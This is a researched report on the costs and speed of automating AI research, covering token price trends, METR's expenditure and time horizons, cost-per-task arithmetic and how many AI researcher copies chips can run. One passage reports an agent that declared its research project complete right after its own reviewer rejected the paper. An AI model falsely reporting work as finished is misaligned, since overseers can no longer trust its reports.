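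The price of a run fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on problems in the style of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, it fell 4.7-fold. The SWE-bench estimate is the most relevant to forecasting AI research, since fixing software is more like research than answering exam questions is, but it comes from 13 data points and its uncertainty range includes no fall at all.

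These rates are much lower than most of Epoch AI's from 2025. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted tokens, their data start after the very fast early falls, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. In 2026 Epoch AI moved closer to their view, putting the trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. It also listed the weaknesses of its earlier estimate, which ignored reasoning models and was unusually likely to be skewed by models that had trained on the test questions.

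The average combines very different rates of decline. Prices fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. Developers can shrink a strong model by distillation, which means training a smaller model on its outputs, but they may gain less by doing this to a model that is already small.

### Where the savings come from

A price can fall because running the model costs less or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms sell access to the same open model, so none can charge much more than the cost of running it. Prices for open models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. If prices across the whole market fell faster, competition probably explains the difference.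 Dividing the fall in open-model prices by the improvement in chips gives the contribution of better algorithms.

| Source of the annual price fall | Science questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| All three multiplied | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical apart from the chips, including better training data, distillation, and designs that use only part of the network for each token. The threefold figure is less certain than the similar values in the two columns make it look, because the uncertainty range for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The figure depends little on the hardware estimate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that chips get 30% cheaper each year, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% more performance per dollar lowers the factor for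 algorithms only to about 3.1.

An AI company that uses its own models for research pays only what they cost to run, so price cuts that come from competition squeezing profits don't lower its research costs. The right rate for forecasting research automation is therefore the price decline due to technical progress alone, about 4.6-fold a year (3.1 × 1.49).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued in an earlier analysis of token prices that competition stops lowering prices once profits fall to a normal level, whereas technical progress could lower them for longer. They also found that the price of input tokens, which the model reads, was falling almost twice as fast as that of output tokens, which it writes. Training on model-generated text uses mostly output tokens, so its cost may fall more slowly than the overall trend implies.

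The same analysis compares the fall in inference prices to Moore's law, but on a scale of months instead of years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai et al., 2025) proposes a successor to Moore's law that tracks how much capability open models get from each weight. It estimates that this "density" doubles about every three and a half months, while the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If this continued, a model half the size of today's best open model would match it in a few months.

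The comparison with Moore's law describes the speed of the densing law well, but it is little evidence of how long the trend will last, because Moore's law held for decades and the densing law rests on only a few years of models. Halving the number of weights also saves nothing if the smaller model has to write twice as many tokens. Epoch AI adds that there is probably a size below which models can't be good general agents, and that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. The trend doesn't have to last for decades to matter here, though. If AI research costs 20 times as much as human research, four or five halvings of its cost are enough to close the gap.

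### Why the best work can get more expensive

Reaching a fixed score gets cheaper over time, but reaching the highest score available gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year. If tokens become ten times cheaper but beating the previous record takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. When spending is held constant, about half of the measured progress on the science questions disappears, while most of the progress on the mathematics and software tasks remains.

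In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that agents may soon be too expensive to use when they first become able to do a task. He used a chart from METR, a research organisation that measures the longest tasks AI agents can complete. The chart shows the length of task that each model completes half the time, given a maximum budget per attempt. Ord divided the budget by the task length to get an hourly rate, which he compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

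Every model has a "sweet spot", the task length at which this rate is lowest. The lowest rate was 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and $40 an hour for o3. The rate was far higher for the longest tasks each model could do. Ord found that Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the point where spending 10% more lengthens the task by only 1%. GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit, almost three times the human rate.

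The models that could do longer tasks generally had higher hourly rates. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, so that practical use would fall further and further behind what models can do in tests. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the costs of some OpenAI models from the price of the older o1, which may have made those estimates several times too high.

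A bigger problem with the hourly rates is that they are based on the budget, which is a limit on what a single attempt may cost, and most attempts cost much less. Raising the limit allows a few expensive successes on very long tasks, which increase the model's measured task length. Dividing the limit by that length therefore treats an ordinary two-hour task as if it cost as much per hour as an unusually long one. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach tasks that long.

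In METR's public data, successful attempts near the limit of a model's ability cost about 3% of what a person would cost for the same task, and this share is no higher for newer models than for older ones. The figure probably understates the cost of typical work, since models are more likely to succeed at the cheaper tasks of any given length. It is still consistent with the rising cost of record scores, since newer models may cost more per task mainly because they do longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them.

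Even if the first capable model is too expensive, the same capability soon becomes cheaper. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI points out that he looked only at models that were the best available at their release, so he missed how quickly others caught up at a lower price. If a model can do a research task at 20 times the human cost, and costs fall 4.6-fold a year, AI matches the human cost in about two years. At 10-fold a year this takes 16 months, and at 900-fold it takes five. Even with this high starting cost, the huge disagreement between estimates of how fast prices fall moves the date by about a year and a half at most.

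### How far a research budget goes

A company deciding how to spend its research budget needs to know how much progress each extra dollar will bring, which it can't work out from the cost of a single task. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

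METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind every entry. Both methods gave an estimate of very roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. METR valued the work at $150 an hour and rounded the total to $2,500.

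Six models then each worked alone for up to five days on a budget of up to $10,000, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no progress that survived retesting. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%. These contributions are small compared with all the human work on the contest up to then, which was worth about $250,000.

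Running a good agent twice doesn't give a company twice the improvement. METR compares research to picking apples. Agents quickly pick the apples they can reach, so a second agent finds none left, while humans work more slowly but can reach higher. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $500 and then nothing more, and a human would have to spend $2,500 to match it. The agent's expenditure horizon is then $2,500. The company saves $2,000, which is less than 1% of a $250,000 project.

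The exact horizons are unreliable because they depend on the rough estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% speed-up costs a human $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. The quality of the agents' work is another problem, since the contest's maintainer would have accepted only changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and described the work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". In METR's set-up, the agents also had constant access to 32 chips and used them wastefully, so experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. The human estimate leaves out chips, although the two contributors said they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on them.

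The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* criticizes the test because several stronger models were already out, and because it provides little information about people who work with AI, as most researchers do. METR agrees with the second point. A researcher who uses AI well should beat both a person and an agent working alone, but METR found in earlier work that AI help sometimes made people slower.

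Jaffe and Sherburn's October results suggest that the comparison between AI and human researchers has changed with newer models. They wrote eight new research tasks and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. Experts and models both proposed experiments, which the same coding agent ran on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Opus 5.5 matched the experts' best scores in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37). The cost figures include wages, tokens and chips.

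Opus 5.5 is a better model than Opus 4.8, but the tasks also differ. Volunteers had spent two years finding the easy improvements to NanoGPT, while nobody had worked on the new tasks before. Agents should look cheapest on new problems, but a company's most important research problems are rarely new. It is also unclear what an agent would achieve with the full $9,123. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, the total cost rose by 53% and the model's efficiency rose by 38%, though the efficiency gain might have been due to chance.

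Cunningham (2026) generalizes the pattern in *Expenditure on Agents*, arguing that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If this is right, when AI takes over a piece of research depends mostly on when it becomes able to do it, and only occasionally on the price.

Spending is a poor guide to how much AI contributes. A sensible company keeps spending on agents, and on people, until another dollar brings only a dollar's worth of research. At that point, spending divided by value equals the elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, a dollar spent on agents yields $10 of research on average, and a dollar spent on people yields $2. Agents could then produce most of the research while taking up a small part of the budget.

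Cheaper tokens don't help an agent that stops before its budget runs out, and agents often do this. *Can AI agants conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects that both ended with more than half of the token budget left. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents had up to 1,000 chip-hours each to train a model, and those that used more did not produce models that people rated more highly. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 chip-hours, and its model beat two that had taken about 1,000. Ten agents are too few to show that extra computing is useless.

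### The cost of a finished task

For tasks that an agent completes some of the time, a simple formula gives the cost:

*Cost per finished task* = (tokens × price per token + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Dividing by the success rate accounts for failures. At a 50% success rate, a company needs two attempts on average for each success, and its staff have to check both. The formula holds only if each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last and the checker catches every failure. It doesn't apply to tasks that are too hard for the agent, where a hundred attempts may all fail.

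Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours at $150 an hour, or $1,200. Suppose also that an AI agent uses 20 million tokens per attempt, at $1 per million, and succeeds half the time, and that the researcher needs an hour to check each attempt. These inputs are illustrative, but the token price is realistic for 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but only $0.50 per million for input it has recently processed, and agents often reread the same files and notes. If an agent reads 300 tokens for each one it writes, and 90% of its input is billed at the $0.50 rate, the average price is about $1 per million tokens.

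Each attempt then costs $20 in tokens and $150 in checking, or $170 in total. If half of attempts succeed, each finished task costs $340, well below the $1,200 for a person. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|
| None | $340 |
| Tokens ten times cheaper | $304 |
| Free tokens | $300 |
| Checking takes half an hour | $190 |
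| Agent succeeds 75% of the time | $227 |
| Checking takes four hours | $1,240 |

A tenfold cut in token prices, which would take about a year and a half if prices fall 4.6-fold a year, saves only $36. Halving the time spent on checking saves $150. When checking is most of the cost, further falls in token prices hardly change when AI becomes cheaper. In the last row, the agent costs slightly more than the person, and even free tokens would only make the two equal, at $1,200.

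Token prices matter more for a task at the limit of what models can do. If the agent needs 300 million tokens at $5 per million, each attempt costs $1,650, including $150 for checking. Half the attempts fail, so each success costs $3,300. For a success to cost less than the $1,200 a human would, the token bill per attempt has to fall from $1,500 to $450, which takes nine or ten months if prices fall 4.6-fold a year. Further price cuts matter less and less, because each success still requires $300 of checking. A company that would accept five times the human cost, as in Anthropic's test for automated research, could use the agent from the start.

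Success rates and checking costs are harder to find than prices, and tests tend to make both look better than they are. METR reported in March 2026 that roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests weren't good enough to add to the real project. If the 50% success rate in the example came from tests like these, the true rate would be nearer 25%, and a finished task would cost $680.

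A clear score makes an agent's work almost free to check and gives the agent a target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of their tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. AI should therefore become cheaper than human researchers first in research where success can be measured automatically, such as making a training run faster. Choosing which problems to work on has no such measure, and it may take months to discover that a choice was bad.

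The formula also leaves out the cost of chips for experiments. In METR's speedrun tests, tokens were only 10 to 30% of the cost of most runs. If tokens make up 20% of a $10,000 run, a tenfold cut in their price saves $1,800. The other $8,000 falls only if chips get cheaper or agents learn to run fewer experiments.

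## How many AI researchers could a company run, and how fast would they work?

Even if a company can automate a piece of research at an acceptable price, it has a limited number of chips to run the model on. It can run many copies slowly or fewer copies quickly. Because of how chips produce tokens, making each copy ten times as fast usually cuts the number of copies by more than 90%.

### Why a model writes one token at a time

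A language model chooses each output token based on all the tokens before it, so it can't start on the tenth token until it has the ninth. But the whole prompt already exists, so the chips can process thousands of input tokens at once. This is much of the reason input tokens cost less than output tokens.

Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight the model uses. The arithmetic is quick, but the processor can hold only a small fraction of the weights at a time, so it has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token. The rate at which it can do this, its memory bandwidth, limits serial speed.

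Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and stores each weight in one byte, for a total of 100 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory. If eight chips split the weights evenly, together they can read 26.8 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes 3.7 milliseconds. That allows at most about 270 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes only about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the processors are idle more than 99% of the time.

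Real systems are slower, because the chips also have to combine their partial results several times in each of the model's layers. Each exchange takes microseconds, however little data it moves. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models these delays. For our example, its figures imply about 13 microseconds per exchange, including the time to start the next calculation. If the example has 80 layers with four exchanges in each, the exchanges take 4.2 milliseconds per token. Chips also sustain only about 75% of their rated bandwidth, so reading the weights takes 5 milliseconds. The total is 9.1 milliseconds per token, or about 110 tokens a second.

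Adding chips doesn't help much. Sixty-four H100s would read the weights in 0.6 milliseconds, but they would sit in eight separate machines, and data moves more slowly between machines than within one. Exchanging data would take 9 milliseconds per token, so the model would write about 104 tokens a second, slightly fewer than on eight chips. Nvidia's newer systems reduce this delay by linking 72 chips closely in one rack.

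More bandwidth helps less than the simple ceiling suggests, at least when the model is working with short texts. Erdil notes that the chip maker Groq had up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth per chip, about 24 times as much as an H100, yet served models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based provider. Each of the three generations of Nvidia chips Erdil compared, ending with the H100, raised serial speed by only about 25% at a given cost per token. Model size also affects speed. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

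Providers can get around part of the limit with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Checking five tokens takes barely longer than producing one, because the chips have to read the weights once either way. The large model keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects, using a rule that leaves the probability distribution of its output unchanged.

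Erdil gives a formula for the gain. If the draft model makes five guesses and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8, a pass yields (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.8), or about 3.4 tokens on average. If each guess takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large model, the round takes as long as 1.5 passes, so the large model generates text 2.2 times as fast. Erdil's full calculation, with costs held constant, gives a gain of 66% for one large open model and about 100% for a larger one.

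A few models, called diffusion models, start from a passage of blanks and fill it in over several rounds, working on every position at once instead of writing one token at a time. In May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison measured an experimental one from Google at 857 tokens a second, but Google compared its quality to that of one of the company's cheapest models.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

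The chips could do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens in the time they take to read the weights once. Providers therefore process many requests together in a batch, and each pass produces one token for every request. Ignoring delays between chips, the eight chips in the example would produce about 80,000 tokens a second with a batch of 300, up from 270 with a single request, without slowing any request. Beyond 300, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so a larger batch slows every request without producing more tokens per second.

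Long texts make batching much less effective. For each request, the chips store intermediate results for all the text so far, called the KV cache, and read this cache again for every new token. The chips can read the weights once for the whole batch, but they must read each request's cache separately. Erdil calculates that with 100,000 tokens of text, each request to Mistral Large 2 needs a 36 GB cache, while the model's weights take up 244 GB. With seven requests in the batch, the chips spend about as long reading caches as reading weights. This matters for research because agents accumulate long records of files, commands and results.

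Many models are also sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion for any one token. At half a byte per weight, one request needs 16 GB of weights per token. But different requests need different weights, so a large batch needs nearly all 500 GB, which slows every request in it.

So a provider that wants speed has to run small batches on many chips and accept much lower throughput. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how large this loss can be. It compares OpenAI's first inference chip, Jalapeño, with Nvidia's Blackwell systems in tests on three open models. The last two columns of the table show how much of its peak throughput each system keeps when it runs at the Nvidia system's top speed.

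| Model | Nvidia's top speed (tokens/s) | Jalapeño's top speed (tokens/s) | Throughput kept by Nvidia | Throughput kept by Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 535 | 1,459 | 1% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 169 | 700 | 1% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 182 | 694 | 1% | 37% |

The Nvidia systems lost 99% of their throughput at their top speed, while Jalapeño kept between a quarter and two thirds of its own at the same speed. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did only 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems. The chip's advantage is therefore mostly that it loses less throughput at high speeds, which OpenAI attributes to a design that keeps data close to where the processors need it.

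OpenAI made these measurements itself, using the chips' rated power rather than the power they drew. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that runs the benchmark OpenAI used, points out that the three models are not the newest open ones, which are harder to get working on a new chip. OpenAI also expected to have a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

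AI contributed to these gains. OpenAI says its models helped the team get in nine months from an initial design to one ready for manufacture. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on the chip as code written by human experts.

### What speed costs now

The leading models write about 50 tokens a second at standard settings. Artificial Analysis measured 54 for GPT-6 Astra, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 for Claude Opus 5.

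Anthropic offers a fast mode that runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast, for $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, which is twice the standard prices in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists a fast mode at twice the standard price, and batch processing at half the standard price.

The premium for speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Willison noted that it cost six times the normal price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up.

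Much higher speeds arrived in the second half of the year. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, on chips from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. In October, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could run at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That would be about 430 tokens a second, based on the standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured.

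### Counting the copies

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. Epoch divided the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

1. *Chips.* OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, and used about 44% of it for inference, which is roughly 480,000 H100s.
2. *Operations per day.* In practice, chips reach only 5 to 30% of their rated speed during inference. At such rates, 480,000 H100s perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day.
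3. *Operations per token.* GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token, and therefore 100 to 600 billion operations. This gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. *A check from usage.* ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens. Combining both methods gave a median of 19 trillion.
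5. *Tokens per working day.* People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in eight hours.

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate using METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the same chips would be equivalent to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

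| Conversion from chips to people | Digital workers at OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for a day of software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to about 300 million) |
| Operations, at 10<sup>15</sup> a second per brain | about 100,000 |

The last row gives a much smaller number because it uses the brain-based method of the older hardware forecasts. All four rows describe the same chips, so the numbers differ only because of the method used to convert chips into researchers.

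The estimate covers only tasks that the models can already do, so seven million digital workers could not have replaced seven million employees. A digital worker is a unit of work per day, so the number of digital workers can differ from the number of copies running. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second around the clock, 19 trillion tokens a day corresponds to about 4 million copies.

Another common method estimates how many AI workers could run on the chips that trained the model, so it doesn't require knowing the company's total stock of chips. The forecaster Tom Davidson assumed that GPT-4's training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, which requires about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. If a token takes 10<sup>12</sup> operations, the same chips can then produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson counted one worker for every 10 tokens a second, which gives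 300,000 workers. Counting one for every 1.2 tokens a second, about the speed of human typing, would give 2.5 million.

Both methods treat every token as equally useful, whichever model produces it. If an early AI researcher needed a thousand times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result, Davidson's 300,000 workers would shrink to 300. But the starting numbers are large enough that even big corrections leave a substantial workforce. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. The low end of its range for the AI workforce that OpenAI alone could run is 40 times as large.

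The best-known forecast of this kind is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many AI researchers the scenario's leading company could run. By the end of 2027, the company would have chips equal to about 15 million H100s and would use 6% of them to run AI researchers. In the summary, the forecast is about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The detailed table gives lower figures, with an average of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. Measured in tokens, that total output is a bit less than 40% of what the summary implies.

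Dean also works out the trade between copies and speed on a set of 1,000 future inference chips running a model with 10 trillion weights:

- With one instance of the model on each chip and 440 requests in each batch, the company runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second.
- With each instance spread over ten chips and only 10 requests in each batch, it runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

The second arrangement is 30 times as fast as the first but runs only 1/440 as many copies, so its total output is about 1/15 as large. Dean expected the company to choose something in between. These figures leave out some delays between chips that Erdil's work covers, so the estimate for the fast arrangement may be too optimistic.

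The forecast depends on two assumptions besides the number of chips. The first is that the company designs its own inference chip, with 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The second is that during 2027 it shrinks its best model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion while making it far more capable. OpenAI now has its own inference chip, but the second assumption is harder to defend because, in the scenario, the smaller model results from AI research that has already sped up enormously. The forecast of a million copies therefore isn't independent evidence that research will speed up.

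Newer figures on chip supply roughly match Dean's forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's main Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power. If each equals 2.5 H100s, as Dean assumes, the world total was about 21 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 18 million Dean had forecast.

Epoch AI then calculated how many tokens those Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6 while giving each user at least 35 tokens a second. It adjusted its model of the hardware to match 111 test runs. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of coding agents, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 they could produce only 500 million.

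For a rough update of the *AI 2027* figure, suppose a company had a tenth of these chips and used 6% of its share to run AI researchers at 50 tokens a second. It could run about 720,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 if each had 25,000 tokens of input, but only 60,000, a twelfth as many, if each had 128,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the record is 174. A stronger model would probably be larger and allow fewer copies.

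Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the same shares would support about 2.4 million and 200,000 copies at the end of 2026. But Epoch's rough indicators of demand are growing about tenfold a year, so the company could rent out the chips that run AI researchers, or sell tokens from them, at a rising price. It could also use the chips for the researchers' own experiments.

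### Why speed is worth more than numbers

A team that works ten times as fast finishes a year of research in about five weeks. A team with ten times as many members usually takes longer than that, because its members duplicate work, wait for each other's results and have to coordinate.

Economists describe this loss with what we can call the parallelism exponent, λ. If *N* equal workers together produce *N*<sup>λ</sup> times as much research as one worker in the same time, then λ = 1 means that no effort goes to waste, and λ = 0 means that extra workers add nothing. With speed *s* included, the formula is:

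*Research per year* = *s* × *N*<sup>λ</sup>

Speed has no exponent because it shortens every step, including waiting and coordination. Bloom and colleagues used λ = 0.75 to allow for duplication in chip research. At that value, ten times the speed gives ten times the research, while ten times the copies gives 10<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 5.6, times as much.

Speed isn't always the better choice, though, because running copies faster reduces their number by a larger factor. In Dean's example, the fast arrangement is 30 times as fast, but the slow one has 440 times as many copies. The two produce equal research if 440<sup>λ</sup> = 30, which gives λ = 0.56. At λ = 0.75, the many slow copies do about three times as much research as the few fast ones, but at λ = 0.4 the fast ones do more than twice as much as the slow ones.

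Anthropic's prices lead to a similar result. In fast mode, a copy of Claude Fable 5.2 writes 2.5 times as many tokens an hour at twice the price per token, so it costs five times as much an hour to run. A company can run one fast copy or five normal ones on the same budget, and the fast copy is the better choice if λ is below 0.57. In February 2026, when fast mode cost six times as much per token, the choice would have been between one fast copy and fifteen normal ones, and the fast copy would have been better only if λ was below 0.34. A lower premium for speed can therefore make fast copies the better choice even if the copies work together just as well as before.

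Nobody has measured λ well for AI researchers, and values from human research may not apply to them. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may duplicate each other's ideas more than a group of people would, as in METR's apple-picking comparison. But Epoch AI suggests that copies could share what each learns, which would let them build up knowledge much faster than people do.

What customers pay for faster tokens is only weak evidence of how fast a company would run AI researchers. Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed to fit his model to the 2024 market, which means buyers would pay up to eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. But many of those buyers were probably serving people who were waiting for an answer. Anthropic recommends the standard speed for long tasks that an agent does alone, and most automated research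 would be this kind of work.

The formula also holds only if every part of the work speeds up equally, and generating tokens faster shortens only the time the model spends writing. Suppose an agent writes for 50 seconds and then runs a test that takes 10 seconds. If it generates tokens eight times as fast, each round takes about 16 seconds instead of 60, so the agent works about 3.7 times as fast. If the test takes ten minutes, the same increase in token speed saves only about 7% of the time.

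OpenAI describes a case where the gain seems larger. Its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. The company says that with Ultrafast mode, it sees this cycle shortening enough to fit several rounds into a working day. This can only apply to short experiments, and OpenAI gives no measurements.

### Does a token measure thought?

The claim that an AI thinks at 50 times human speed assumes that every token of output represents the same amount of thinking. Willison reports that Taalas, a Canadian hardware company, built a chip that runs a small 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 17,000 tokens a second. That is more than 300 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't make Llama a faster researcher.

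Good models also differ in how many tokens they need to get the same result. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with less than an eighth of the tokens, so at the same serial speed it would finish in less than an eighth of the time.

Estimates of human thinking speed are also uncertain. The figure of 380 words a minute is based on treating thinking as silent speech, but a researcher looking at a graph may notice something wrong without putting it into words. Dean's forecast assumes that people think at 10 words a second, while Epoch AI's figure is a little over 6, so "50 times human speed" means a different speed in each calculation. Epoch AI adds that the number of AI tokens equivalent to one human token depends on the task. In translation, for instance, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

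A better test is how long the model takes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. At 54 tokens a second, a model writes words about six times as fast as a person thinks. But if it has to write the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used on METR's one-hour tasks, it needs between half an hour and five hours. By that measure its speed is between a fifth of a person's and twice a person's. (It would do better if many of those tokens were input, which it can read much faster than it writes.)

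The same conversion changes the *AI 2027* forecast. Its 500 words a second is about 670 tokens a second. At that rate, a model that uses as many tokens per task as GPT-5 would finish an hour of human work in 2.5 to 25 minutes. It would work about 2 to 24 times as fast as a person, rather than the forecast 50 times. Models that need fewer tokens would come closer to 50 times or pass it, even on the same chips.

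## When will AI be able to carry out a whole research project?

Many fast copies of a model help a company only with work the model can finish. If a copy stops making progress after a few hours' worth of research, a person still has to take over. Forecasters therefore also track the length of the tasks a model can complete, usually with METR's time horizon. They extend its trend to estimate when it will reach the length of a research project, much as Moravec extended the trend in the price of computing to estimate when affordable computers would match the brain.

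### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It reflects task difficulty, not how long the model runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores the results. Each model then attempts every task six times. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rate. The curve can be written as:

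*Probability of success* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>β</sup> has to equal a quarter. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

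A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that only retries failed tasks will therefore never finish some of them.

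### From minutes to a working week

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

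| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
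| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a working week | not given |

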